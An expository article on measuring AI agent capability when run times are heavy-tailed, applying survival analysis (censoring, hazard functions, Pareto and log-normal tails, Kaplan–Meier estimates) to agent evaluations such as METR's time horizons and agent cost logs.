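# Measuring AI agent capability when task completion times are heavy-tailed

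## Completion times, long tails and unfinished runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It works on a task by running a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Researchers measure how capable agents are by counting how many tasks in a set they complete, and increasingly by how long a task they can manage. Most attempts end quickly, a few take very long, and some would never end unless stopped. The average time can therefore depend on a few very long attempts, which tend to be the ones that were stopped before they finished.

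Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades in survival analysis, the study of how long it takes until some event happens. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, explains that such data need their own methods because some patients have not yet had the event when a study closes, and because the times are skewed, with most events early and a few very late. Agent runs have both features, so most of the vocabulary applies to them too.

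### Agents, tasks and runs

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a program called a scaffold, which turns that text into actions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested most of their models with a very simple scaffold. The model writes one command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits its answer or the attempt reaches a preset usage threshold. Evaluators may set this threshold, the time limit, in minutes, steps, dollars or tokens, which are the fragments of words that models read and write.

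A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Evaluators repeat runs because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran each agent about eight times on each task.

A task consists of instructions, some starting files and a rule for scoring the answer. It also has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system, by contrast, is a single task, because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

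### Human time and running time

One of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, munge_data, asks the agent to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. Skilled people needed 56 minutes. This figure is the task's human time, which serves as a measure of difficulty and is the same whichever agent attempts the task.

Running time is how long the agent itself works on a task. Suppose one agent finishes munge_data in 4 minutes and another works on it for three hours before the evaluator stops it. Both attempted the same 56-minute task, so the second agent's three-hour running time does not show that it can do three-hour tasks.

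METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the details of the setup.

### Ten runs with a 60-minute limit

A small invented data set can show most of the difficulties. An evaluator makes ten runs and stops any that reach 60 minutes.

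| How the run ended | Running time, minutes |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5, 8, 12, 20, 30 |
| Wrong answer submitted | 15, 25 |
| Still running at the limit | 60, 60, 60 |

The five solved runs average 15 minutes. All ten runs took 295 minutes in total, and the three unfinished runs account for 180 of those (61%). Someone who knew only that the agent solves half its tasks, in 15 minutes on average, might expect ten runs to take 150 minutes, but they took nearly twice as long.

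Correct answers, wrong answers and giving up are competing outcomes, because a run can end in only one of them. Agents differ in how they tend to fail. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs by two OpenAI models, both now superseded. Of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed and 8 from abandoning the task too early. Of 32 failures by the later o1, only 2 were repetitions and 16 were early abandonment. An agent that repeats itself tends to run into the limit, whereas one that abandons the task submits a wrong answer quickly and so looks fast.

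### Censoring and truncation

The evaluator knows only that each of the three unfinished runs would have taken more than 60 minutes. Statisticians call such times censored, or more exactly right-censored, because the missing part lies to the right on the time axis. Clark and colleagues list three ways this happens to patients: the study closes first, the researchers lose contact, or some other event makes further observation impossible. For agent runs, the time limit corresponds to the study closing, a server crash to losing contact, and a wrong submission to the other event, since it ends the run before anyone learns when a correct answer would have come. Whether to treat a wrong answer as censoring depends on the evaluator's question. More rarely, an evaluator first looks after ten minutes and finds a run already finished, which makes its time left-censored, or checks every ten minutes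 and knows only the interval in which the run finished.

Truncation loses more information than censoring, because a truncated run never enters the data. A censored time still shows that the run lasted at least an hour, which an analyst can use. If the evaluator's software saved a record only when an agent submitted an answer, the table above would have seven entries and no sign of the other three runs. Truncation can also remove short runs. Software that logged only runs longer than ten minutes would drop the runs of 5 and 8 minutes and make the agent look slower. A report that gives only the average time of "completed runs" truncates the data for its readers, who can't tell how many runs were censored.

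### The survival function and the hazard

Let T be the time until some event. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival curve S(t) depends on which event is being timed. Here the event is the end of a run, for whatever reason. Eight of the ten runs were still going after 10 minutes, five after 20 and three after 30, so the observed S(t) is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 at those times. It stays at 0.3 until the time limit, and there are no data beyond that. In medicine the event is often death, so a high curve is good, but with agents the event is usually finishing, so a curve that stays high means that runs take a long time.

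The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t, given that it has not happened before. Where f(t) is the probability density of T,

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

The hazard's denominator includes only the runs still going. Eight runs passed 10 minutes, and three of them ended in the next ten. Five passed 20 minutes, and two of them ended in the next ten. Three passed 30 minutes, and none of them ended in the following half hour. Ten runs are far too few to establish a trend, but a falling hazard would produce this kind of pattern.

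Each function determines the other, through

S(t) = exp(−∫ h(u) du), with the integral running from 0 to t.

Clark and colleagues illustrate a falling hazard with data on 825 women who had ovarian cancer. About a third died within a year of diagnosis, and the death rate among those still alive was lower after that.

### Four distributions

A distribution is heavy-tailed if S(t), the probability of a value greater than t, falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. This means that exp(λt) × S(t) grows without bound for every rate λ above zero. A distribution can have a long average time without being heavy-tailed, as an exponential distribution with a mean of a year does.

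Writers on completion times mostly use four distributions. The last three columns of the table give worked values for a version of each with a median of 20 minutes, meaning half the runs end by then.

| Distribution | S(t) | Hazard | Still running at 60 minutes | Still running at 100 hours | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | λ, constant | 12.5% | effectively none | 29 minutes |
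| Weibull, shape k = 0.5 | exp(−(t/s)^k) | (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1) | 30% | 1 in 160,000 | 83 minutes |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | 1 − Φ((log t − μ)/σ) | rises, then falls | 23% | 1 in 14,000 | 62 minutes |
| Pareto, exponent α = 1 | (m/t)^α for t ≥ m | α/t, always falling | 17% | 1 in 600 | infinite |

The exponential distribution has a constant hazard, so it is memoryless. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares it to radioactive decay, where the half-life is the median remaining lifetime from any moment. If the median is 20 minutes, a run that has lasted three hours still has an even chance of ending in the next 20 minutes.

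The Weibull distribution adds a shape parameter k to the exponential distribution's scale parameter s, and the two distributions are the same when k = 1. The hazard rises with time if k is above 1, as it does for parts that wear out, and falls if k is below 1, which makes the tail heavy. With k = 0.5, a run that has lasted 40 minutes is half as likely to end in the next moment as one that has lasted 10.

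In the log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the time is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and all logarithms are natural.) The log-normal is a natural first guess when many factors multiply together. Its hazard rises from zero to a peak and then keeps falling. According to Kwa and colleagues, human task times are roughly log-normal.

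The Pareto distribution starts at a minimum time m, and its tail falls as a power of t, more slowly than any of the others. Its hazard is α/t, so the longer a run has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. At α = 1, a run has an even chance of at least doubling its current length, whether it has lasted one hour or ten.

The two "still running" columns rank the heavy-tailed distributions in opposite orders. At 60 minutes, the Weibull has the most runs outstanding and the Pareto the fewest. At 100 hours, the Pareto has over 200 times as many as the Weibull. An evaluator with a 60-minute limit sees only the first column, and the share of runs unfinished at that point is a poor guide to how heavy the tail is.

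Unlike all four of these curves, a real one may never fall to zero. If the event is a correct answer and some runs would never produce one, S(t) levels off at the fraction of runs that would never succeed. The mean time to a correct answer is then infinite, whatever distribution the other runs follow.

### What a heavy tail does to the mean

For a log-normal time the gap between mean and median has a simple formula. Write the time as T = exp(μ + σZ), where Z follows the standard bell curve. Half the values of Z lie below zero, so the median of T is exp(μ). The mean is exp(μ) times the average of exp(σZ). To find that average, multiply exp(σz) by the density of Z, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2), and complete the square in the exponent:

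σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2

The second term on the right describes a bell curve that has merely moved to centre on σ, and the area under it is still 1. What remains is exp(σ²/2), and so

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The ratio of the mean to the median grows quickly with the spread, σ, because σ is squared inside an exponential. The mean is 1.6 times the median at σ = 1, 7.4 times at σ = 2 and 90 times at σ = 3.

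Human task times have comparatively mild tails. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put σ at 0.78 for single attempts by skilled people at the same task, which makes the mean about 36% larger than the median. METR's human times are geometric means (average the logarithms, then convert back), which estimate the median when the data are log-normal. In a January note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) calculated that ordinary averages would raise the figures by about 25%. One would expect a gap somewhat below 36% when each task has only a few timed attempts, because three or four attempts seldom show the full spread.

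For the Pareto distribution the mean may not exist. The mean of any positive time equals the area under its survival function. Up to the minimum m that area is m, since nothing has ended yet. Beyond m one has to add up (m/t)^α. If α is above 1 the total is finite and equals αm/(α − 1). With m at 10 minutes and α at 1.1 it comes to 110 minutes, although half of the runs end within 19. If α is exactly 1, the area up to a limit L is

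m × (1 + log(L/m))

and this has no ceiling. With m at 10 minutes it is 28 minutes for a limit of one hour, 51 minutes for ten hours and 74 minutes for a hundred hours. Every tenfold increase in the limit adds another 23 minutes, for ever. Below α = 1 the growth is faster still.

When the mean completion time is infinite, the average of the recorded times is still finite, but it never settles as runs are added. It drifts down for a while, then one very long run raises it again. A restricted mean, which counts each run only up to a fixed time limit, is always finite. For the ten runs above, it is 29.5 minutes. A restricted mean makes sense only together with its limit, because the same distribution can give 28, 51 or 74 minutes depending on the limit chosen.

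### The 50% time horizon

The best-known measure of agent capability in units of time belongs to the human clock. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its fitted success probability is one half. Kwa and colleagues scored every run as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the results. For a task of human time t,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

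Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Each agent has its own fitted h and β. At t = h the exponent is zero, so p is one half. The formula is easier to use when written as the odds of success, which are (h/t)^β. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the agent's chance of success is 67% on a one-hour task, 50% at two hours, 33% at four and 20% at eight.

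METR writes the horizon at any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At an 80% success rate this is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes in the example. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

In METR's 2025 measurements, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that would take a person about a work week,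 and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

METR's January note describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent with a horizon of a work week has not necessarily run for a week, or even for a day. Running time is not in the formula and affects the horizon only indirectly, because a run that reaches the limit without a correct answer counts as a failure. The three unfinished runs in the ten-run example would score the same as the two wrong answers.

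A 50% time horizon could mean that the agent always solves half of the tasks of that length, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR says actual performance falls between the two. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

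The curve can also be read as a survival function, where t is the time a human takes to do the task and the event is failure. Ord points out that this is the survival function of a log-logistic distribution. For tasks much longer than the horizon, it falls as t to the power −β, which is a Pareto tail. Ord finds that an exponential curve fits the early data about as well, but the two curves predict very different success rates on long tasks. At eight times the horizon, the exponential gives 0.4% and the log-logistic with β = 1 gives 11%.

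The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated this relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and outside that range the relation was close to the one the formula assumes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

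Because the curve has only two parameters, results on short tasks also affect its fit on long ones, sometimes in the wrong direction. In its March note, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the fitted horizon fell to 9 hours, because without those few failures on easy tasks the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

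## Why a few tasks take most of the time

A typical job that programmers give an AI agent costs well under a dollar, but a few cost more than $100. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged their own everyday use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The log covers 4,265 sessions by 43 people between September 2025 and June 2026. A session is one continuing conversation with the agent and contains one or more requests. A request covers everything the agent does between the user's instruction and the final answer. Each request consists of steps, and a step is one call to the model plus any commands the model issues in that call.

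| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a session | $9.70 | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 |
| Cost of a request | $1.01 | $0.33 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Cost of a step | $0.11 | $0.07 | $0.20 | $0.72 |
| Running time of a request | 4.3 minutes | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 43.9 minutes |

Half of the sessions cost at most $0.61 each, and together they account for no more than 3% of the spending. The most expensive 1% account for at least 18%, and the most expensive 10% for at least 41%. Costs are more uneven across sessions than across requests or steps. The mean cost is 16 times the median for sessions, 3 times for requests and 1.6 times for steps. Sessions vary so much partly because the median session contains a single request, while 1% of sessions contain at least 137. A session's clock time can't be used as its running time, because 92% of it is time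 a person spends reading, thinking or away from the keyboard.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more users and measures turns, which are close to single requests. A turn lasts from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn across all interactive use took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell to about 42. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the median didn't show the change. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic attributes it partly to users trusting the tool with more ambitious work.

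The slowest 1% of requests in TraceLab took about as long as the slowest 0.1% of Anthropic's turns. The people in TraceLab were building and testing research systems, which probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic's figures also understate the tail a little, because users stopped some turns that would have lasted longer. Users interrupt between 5% and 9% of turns, depending on their experience, and 17% of those interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

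Agents spend much of a long run waiting for other programs. In TraceLab, commands and other tools took 60% of the running time of requests. Only 4% of tool calls lasted over a minute, but they accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications and found running times from seconds to several hours. In five of the ten, tools and environments took at least as much time as the model. In an agent that does machine-learning research, the experiments took 90% of the time, so a faster model would hardly shorten its runs.

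### Differences between tasks and between runs

Everyday logs can't be used to separate hard tasks from unlucky runs, because people seldom give an agent the same task twice. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with tests that check the repair. They counted the tokens used in each run. Averaged over models and runs, the problem with the highest token use took about 7 million more tokens than the one with the lowest. When one model repeated one problem, the largest of its four runs used on average about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and up to 30 times as many.

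These figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a difference and the other a ratio, and 500 problems leave more room for extremes than four runs. If the costs of repeated runs are log-normal, though, the logarithms of four runs span about 2.06σ on average. A twofold ratio then means a σ of about one third, which puts the mean only 6% above the median. Run-to-run variation on a typical problem is therefore far too small to make costs as uneven as they are across TraceLab sessions. Most of that unevenness has to come from differences between tasks, and some from a minority of tasks whose costs vary much more between runs. A 30-fold ratio is practically impossible with a σ of one third, and Bai and colleagues found that costs varied more from run to run on more expensive problems.

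Experts' estimates of how long a task would take a human developer predict these differences poorly. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between those estimates and token use, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average for tasks estimated at over an hour.

### Delays that multiply

Suppose a task's running time is the product of several factors: the number of files, the faults per file, the attempts per repair and the time each test run takes. The logarithm of the running time is then the sum of the factors' logarithms. Sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution, so the running time tends towards a log-normal one. Delays that only add together don't have this effect.

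Suppose five independent factors are each equally likely to double or halve a task's baseline time. The average time is then 1.25 to the fifth power, or about 3 times the baseline. All five factors double the time for one task in 32 on average. Such tasks take 32 times the baseline and account for about a third of all the time spent.

The tail of costs is stretched further because the model rereads the whole conversation at each step. An agent that adds c tokens per step has therefore read about c × n²/2 tokens after n steps. Chang and colleagues describe this quadratic growth, in which doubling the number of steps quadruples the tokens. If step counts are log-normal, the σ of the token count is twice as large, and if they follow a Pareto distribution, the exponent α is halved. A step count with α = 1.5 has a finite mean, but the token count would have α = 0.75 and an infinite mean. In practice,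 providers reduce the cost of this rereading by charging about a tenth of the normal price for text that the model has recently read. Agents also summarise their history when it grows too long, which happened in about a tenth of TraceLab's sessions. Even so, rereading old context made up 59.5% of the cost that Zhu and colleagues recorded.

### An early wrong turn

Computer scientists observed heavy-tailed running times long before AI agents existed. A combinatorial solver looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, such as a school timetable without clashes. It fixes one value at a time, and when it reaches a contradiction it backtracks and tries another. In *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) believed they were the first to find such distributions in a purely computational setting. In a fuller account, *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability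 and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) ran a solver that broke ties at random 10,000 times on the same partly filled grid, in which every symbol had to appear once in each row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. The average number of backtracks never settled as they added more runs.

They attribute this to a few critical choices that largely determine the rest. A run that happens to get these right at the start finishes almost at once, but one that gets any of them wrong may try a vast number of arrangements of the unimportant variables before it returns to the mistake.

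A little arithmetic turns this into a power law. Say that the fruitless branch is more than d levels deep with probability 2^(−d), and that searching d levels takes 3^d steps. A search lasts longer than t steps when d exceeds log t / log 3, so

S(t) = 2^(−log t / log 3) = t^(−log 2 / log 3) ≈ t^(−0.63)

The mean is infinite because each extra level triples the running time but only halves the chance of reaching that level. Gomes and colleagues estimated exponents between 0.10 and 0.67 in eight cases, all below 1, the range in which the mean is infinite. A real solver's mean running time is finite because its search tree is finite, but a run on a hard problem would rarely search the whole tree.

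The heavy tail didn't appear for problems with no solution, for some easy problems, or for a solver that adjusts a complete trial solution bit by bit. On one planning problem, the tail exponent was 0.36 for one solver and 0.67 for another that was better at tracing contradictions back to their source. Restarting at random removed the tail.

An agent that misreads a bug at the start may likewise spend hours building on that mistake. But an agent can drop an idea at any moment, while a backtracking solver must exhaust a bad branch before leaving it. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's most expensive runs on a problem contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. An early mistake would produce this pattern, but so would an agent getting stuck in a simple loop.

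### Different tasks pooled together

A pool of tasks can have a heavy tail even if no single task does. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard λ, so that its running time is exponential, and that λ differs from task to task. The survival function of the whole pool is the average of exp(−λt) over all the tasks. Let λ follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with shape a and scale b. Its density is λ^(a−1) × exp(−λ/b) / (Γ(a) × b^a), where Γ is the gamma function. Then

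S(t) = 1/(Γ(a) × b^a) × ∫ λ^(a−1) × exp(−λ(t + 1/b)) dλ, with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

The integral has the standard value Γ(a) × (t + 1/b)^(−a). The gamma functions cancel, and what is left is

S(t) = (1 + bt)^(−a)

For large t, the share of runs still going falls as t^(−a), which is a Pareto tail. The hazard of the pool, ab/(1 + bt), falls over time even though the hazard of each task is constant, because quick tasks finish first and the remaining runs come increasingly from slow tasks. With a = 1 and b = 1/20 per minute, half of the runs end within 20 minutes, and the average hazard among those still going after an hour is a quarter of what it was at the start. The mean running time of the pool is infinite in this case, even though each task has a finite mean.

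The gamma distribution is convenient, but other distributions of stopping rates can also produce a power-law tail. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) contains a more general theorem about the length of single replies from a language model. If the density of stopping rates behaves like λ^(a−1) near zero, where the slowest cases lie, the probability that a reply is longer than t falls as t^(−a) for large t, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. A finite set of tasks therefore can't have an exact power-law tail under this model, because its slowest task eventually dominates the tail, and that task's completion time is exponentially distributed.

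Repeated runs of a single task can test the pooling explanation. It fails for the solvers, which showed heavy tails even on individual problems. It fits coding agents better, because their costs vary a lot between problems but usually little between runs of the same problem. However, the assumption of a constant hazard looks wrong. If running times were exponential, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 12 times as much as the cheapest, but Bai and colleagues found a twofold ratio. The cost of an individual task seems fairly predictable, and the long tail comes from differences in cost between tasks. The same pooling can also make success appear to fall more slowly on longer tasks.

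### Loops and dead ends

Some runs would never finish. An agent may repeat a command that cannot work, wait for a server that will never answer or keep editing a file to satisfy a test that is itself broken. If π is the never-finishing fraction and S₀(t) describes the other runs, then

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(t)

With π at 5%, every hour added to the time limit adds at least 3 minutes to the average running time, without end.

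Bai and colleagues have indirect evidence of such runs. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed 100 others. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they all failed than on those they all solved. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens per run, while Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used about 2 million extra. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop.

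A slow run can look identical to one that will never finish. When Gomes and colleagues ran a solver on a school timetabling problem, 5% of the runs had found no solution after a million backtracks. Each of those runs would have succeeded eventually, because the solver's bookkeeping guarantees that it covers every possibility. An agent has no such guarantee, and a record of its first million steps can't show that it will eventually succeed.

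### How to check for a heavy tail

A common first check is to plot log S(t) against log t. A Pareto tail gives a straight line with slope −α, a log-normal bends down gradually, and an exponential bends down steeply. If some runs never finish, the curve flattens. Wörz and Lorenz (2021) used such plots to check log-normal fits to the difficulty of logic problems. They warn against relying on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted curves. If the true chance of a very long run is 0.0001 and the fit puts it at 0.001, the gap is only 0.0009, but the estimate is ten times too high.

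This matters for the study of reply lengths, which applied that test to 100 generated replies for each of 1,000 chatbot prompts. The exponential distribution passed for 11% of prompts, the log-normal for 60% and the log-t, a relative of the log-normal with a heavier tail, for 93%. These pass rates are good evidence against the exponential, but they don't establish that the log-t is right about the tail, because they reflect the bulk of the replies more than the longest ones. The choice of distribution has consequences because the log-t has an infinite mean. The study could calculate an expected length only by capping each reply's length at the system's maximum.

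The mean excess is the average time a run still has to go, given that it has already lasted for a time u:

e(u) = E[T − u | T > u]

The mean excess is the average time remaining for runs that have already lasted a time u. For an exponential distribution, it is constant. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, it equals u/(α − 1), so it rises in a straight line as u increases. With α = 1.5, a run that has lasted 10 minutes has 20 more to go on average, and one that has lasted 100 minutes has 200 more. The log-normal's mean excess also rises in the tail, but more slowly than a straight line. If α is 1 or less, the Pareto's true mean excess is infinite, and the plotted averages are erratic.

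The third method estimates α directly. Take the r runs that lasted longer than some threshold u and compute

α̂ = r / Σ log(xᵢ/u)

This is the Hill estimator, and its standard error is roughly α̂/√r. A run censored at the time limit L adds log(L/u) to the sum in the denominator but doesn't count towards r, because no one saw it end. Gomes and colleagues adapted the estimator in much the same way for the runs they stopped, usually at a million backtracks.

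In the earlier example, six of the ten runs lasted longer than 15 minutes: three ended after 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and three were still going at 60. Dropping the unfinished runs gives α̂ = 2.0, which implies a finite mean. Treating them as if they had ended at 60 minutes gives 1.1. The correct calculation gives 0.53, which implies an infinite mean, but the standard error is about 0.3 and the calculation assumes a Pareto tail. One can check that assumption by raising the threshold. The estimate should level off if the data are Pareto, but it keeps rising if they are log-normal.

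### Why the shape of the tail is hard to settle

On a log-log plot, the slope of a log-normal tail steepens by roughly 2.3/σ² for each tenfold increase in time. When σ is 2 or 3 the bend is slight, and a short stretch of the curve looks straight. Take a log-normal with a median of 8 minutes and σ = 2, and compare it with a distribution that is identical up to one hour and then follows a Pareto tail with α = 1. Out of 1,000 runs, these are the numbers one would expect to find still going:

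| Time | Log-normal | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 157 | 157 |
| 3 hours | 60 | 52 |
| 10 hours | 15 | 16 |
| 30 hours | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 hours | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The gap of eight runs at three hours is little more than chance variation. The curves cross after that and separate clearly only where hardly any runs are left. Yet the log-normal has a mean of 59 minutes, while the Pareto version has an infinite mean.

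It is also unclear which distribution fits TraceLab's request times. A log-normal that matches their median and 90th percentile has a σ of 1.8 and predicts a 99th percentile of 42 minutes, close to the recorded 44. But it predicts a mean of 3.2 minutes, below the recorded 4.3. Replacing the slowest tenth with a Pareto tail through the 90th and 99th percentiles raises the predicted mean to 4.9 minutes, which is too high.

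Large experiments have not always settled the matter either. Wörz and Lorenz rewrote each of their logic problems in 5,000 equivalent ways and solved every version 100 times. The log-normal fitted very well, and where it failed at the hard end, the observed curve mostly fell more slowly than the fitted one. In the full-length version, *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022), Lorenz and Wörz preferred the Johnson SB distribution, which can come very close to a log-normal but has a maximum value and so, strictly speaking, no heavy tail. Repeating an experiment can also change the conclusion. *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) fitted power laws to how often agents consulted each item in their memory, which is a different quantity from running time. Three runs of the same setup gave exponents between 2.35 and 2.41, but two passed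 the test of fit comfortably and the third fell just short of the threshold.

A time limit makes the problem worse because it removes the runs that would distinguish the curves. A ten-hour limit would remove the last two rows of the table. It would also make the mean excess plot misleading: no recorded time can exceed the limit, so the plotted line would drop to zero there even if the true one kept rising forever. With 10,000 runs, the counts at three hours would be 598 and 523, which is enough to distinguish these two curves, but the runs would still contain no information about what happens after ten hours. Beyond that limit, the log-normal would add a total of 17 minutes to the mean, while the Pareto tail would add 22 minutes for every further tenfold increase in time.

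## Estimating completion times from runs that were cut off

In the ten-run example, the seven runs that ended before the 60-minute limit lasted 16.4 minutes on average. The other three were still going at the limit. If the evaluator had let them continue and they had ended after 90, 150 and 600 minutes, the average of all ten would have been 95.5 minutes, almost six times as long.

Averaging only the finished runs leaves out the longer ones, and a shorter limit leaves out more of them. With a 22-minute limit, the finished runs in the same data would average 12 minutes, so the agent would look faster even though it hadn't changed. Counting each unfinished run as if it had ended at the limit is less misleading, but the average is still too low because those runs would have taken longer than the limit. This method gives 29.5 minutes with the 60-minute limit and 17 minutes with the 22-minute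 limit.

Some published evaluations leave out runs that were cut off, and others record the time used up to the cutoff. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 35,000 runs to compare ways of shortening an agent's history. Its success rates cover every run, but its main comparisons of tokens, cost and latency leave out runs that reached the time limit. With one of the three models, two of the methods often reached that limit, so the comparisons omit many of those methods' slowest runs. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests how well agents analyse biological data, records the time and money spent on an unfinished run before it stopped.

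Dropping unfinished runs can also distort a comparison between two agents. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the time limit stopped 12.6% of the larger model's runs on one set of tasks and 0.3% of the smaller model's. Averaging only the finished runs would therefore exclude far more of the larger model's runs.

### The Kaplan–Meier curve

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard remedy in 1958. Their method estimates S(t) without guessing when the unfinished runs would have ended. It goes through the recorded times in order. At each time tⱼ when one or more runs ended, let nⱼ be the number still under observation just before, and dⱼ the number that ended. The fraction dⱼ/nⱼ estimates the hazard at that moment, and the curve is the product of the chances of getting past each such moment:

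S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all tⱼ up to t

A censored run counts towards n until the evaluator stops observing it, and it never adds to d.

In the ten-run example, the curve falls to 9/10 after the first ending, to 9/10 × 8/9 = 8/10 after the second, and to 3/10 after the seventh. Simple counting gives the same answer because all the censored runs stopped at the same moment. The standard error of the final estimate, 0.3, is 0.14, so ten runs give only a rough estimate.

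The method becomes useful when runs are cut off at different times. Suppose half of an agent's runs need one hour and half need ten, so the true mean is 5.5 hours. The server crashes at random, on average once every ten hours. About 90% of the short runs finish but only 37% of the long ones do, so the completed runs average 3.6 hours. The Kaplan–Meier curve corrects for this. Of the runs still under observation at one hour, half end there, so the curve drops to 0.5. All the runs that reach ten hours end there, so the curve drops to zero. The area under the curve is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 hours.

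Evaluators often repeat crashed runs instead. *MorpheusAI* (2026), in which agents build simulations of living tissue, restarted runs from scratch after infrastructure failures but counted time-outs as results. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, has 768 scored runs from its eight main agents. Another 341 runs ended in API failures, cancellations or runtime errors and were replaced by continuations or new runs. Restarting until a run finishes without crashing brings back the bias, since short runs are less likely to crash. The bias is small if running time depends mainly on the task, because every task still gets its full number of runs. It can be large if running times vary widely between runs of the same task. Continuing an interrupted run from where it stopped avoids the problem.

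### Wrong answers treated as censored

An evaluator usually wants to know when a correct answer arrives rather than when a run ends. One could apply the Kaplan–Meier method to correct answers alone and treat the two wrong answers as censored at 15 and 25 minutes, as in the fourth column of the table.

| Minute | What happened | Runs going just before | Kaplan–Meier: no correct answer yet | Cumulative incidence of correct answers |
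|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct answer | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 8 | Correct answer | 9 | 80% | 20% |
| 12 | Correct answer | 8 | 70% | 30% |
| 15 | Wrong answer | 7 | 70% | 30% |
| 20 | Correct answer | 6 | 58.3% | 40% |
| 25 | Wrong answer | 5 | 58.3% | 40% |
| 30 | Correct answer | 4 | 43.8% | 50% |
| 60 | Three runs reach the limit | 3 | 43.8% | 50% |

The Kaplan–Meier column ends at 43.8%, which would mean a 56% chance of a correct answer within 60 minutes. But the agent solved only five of the ten runs.

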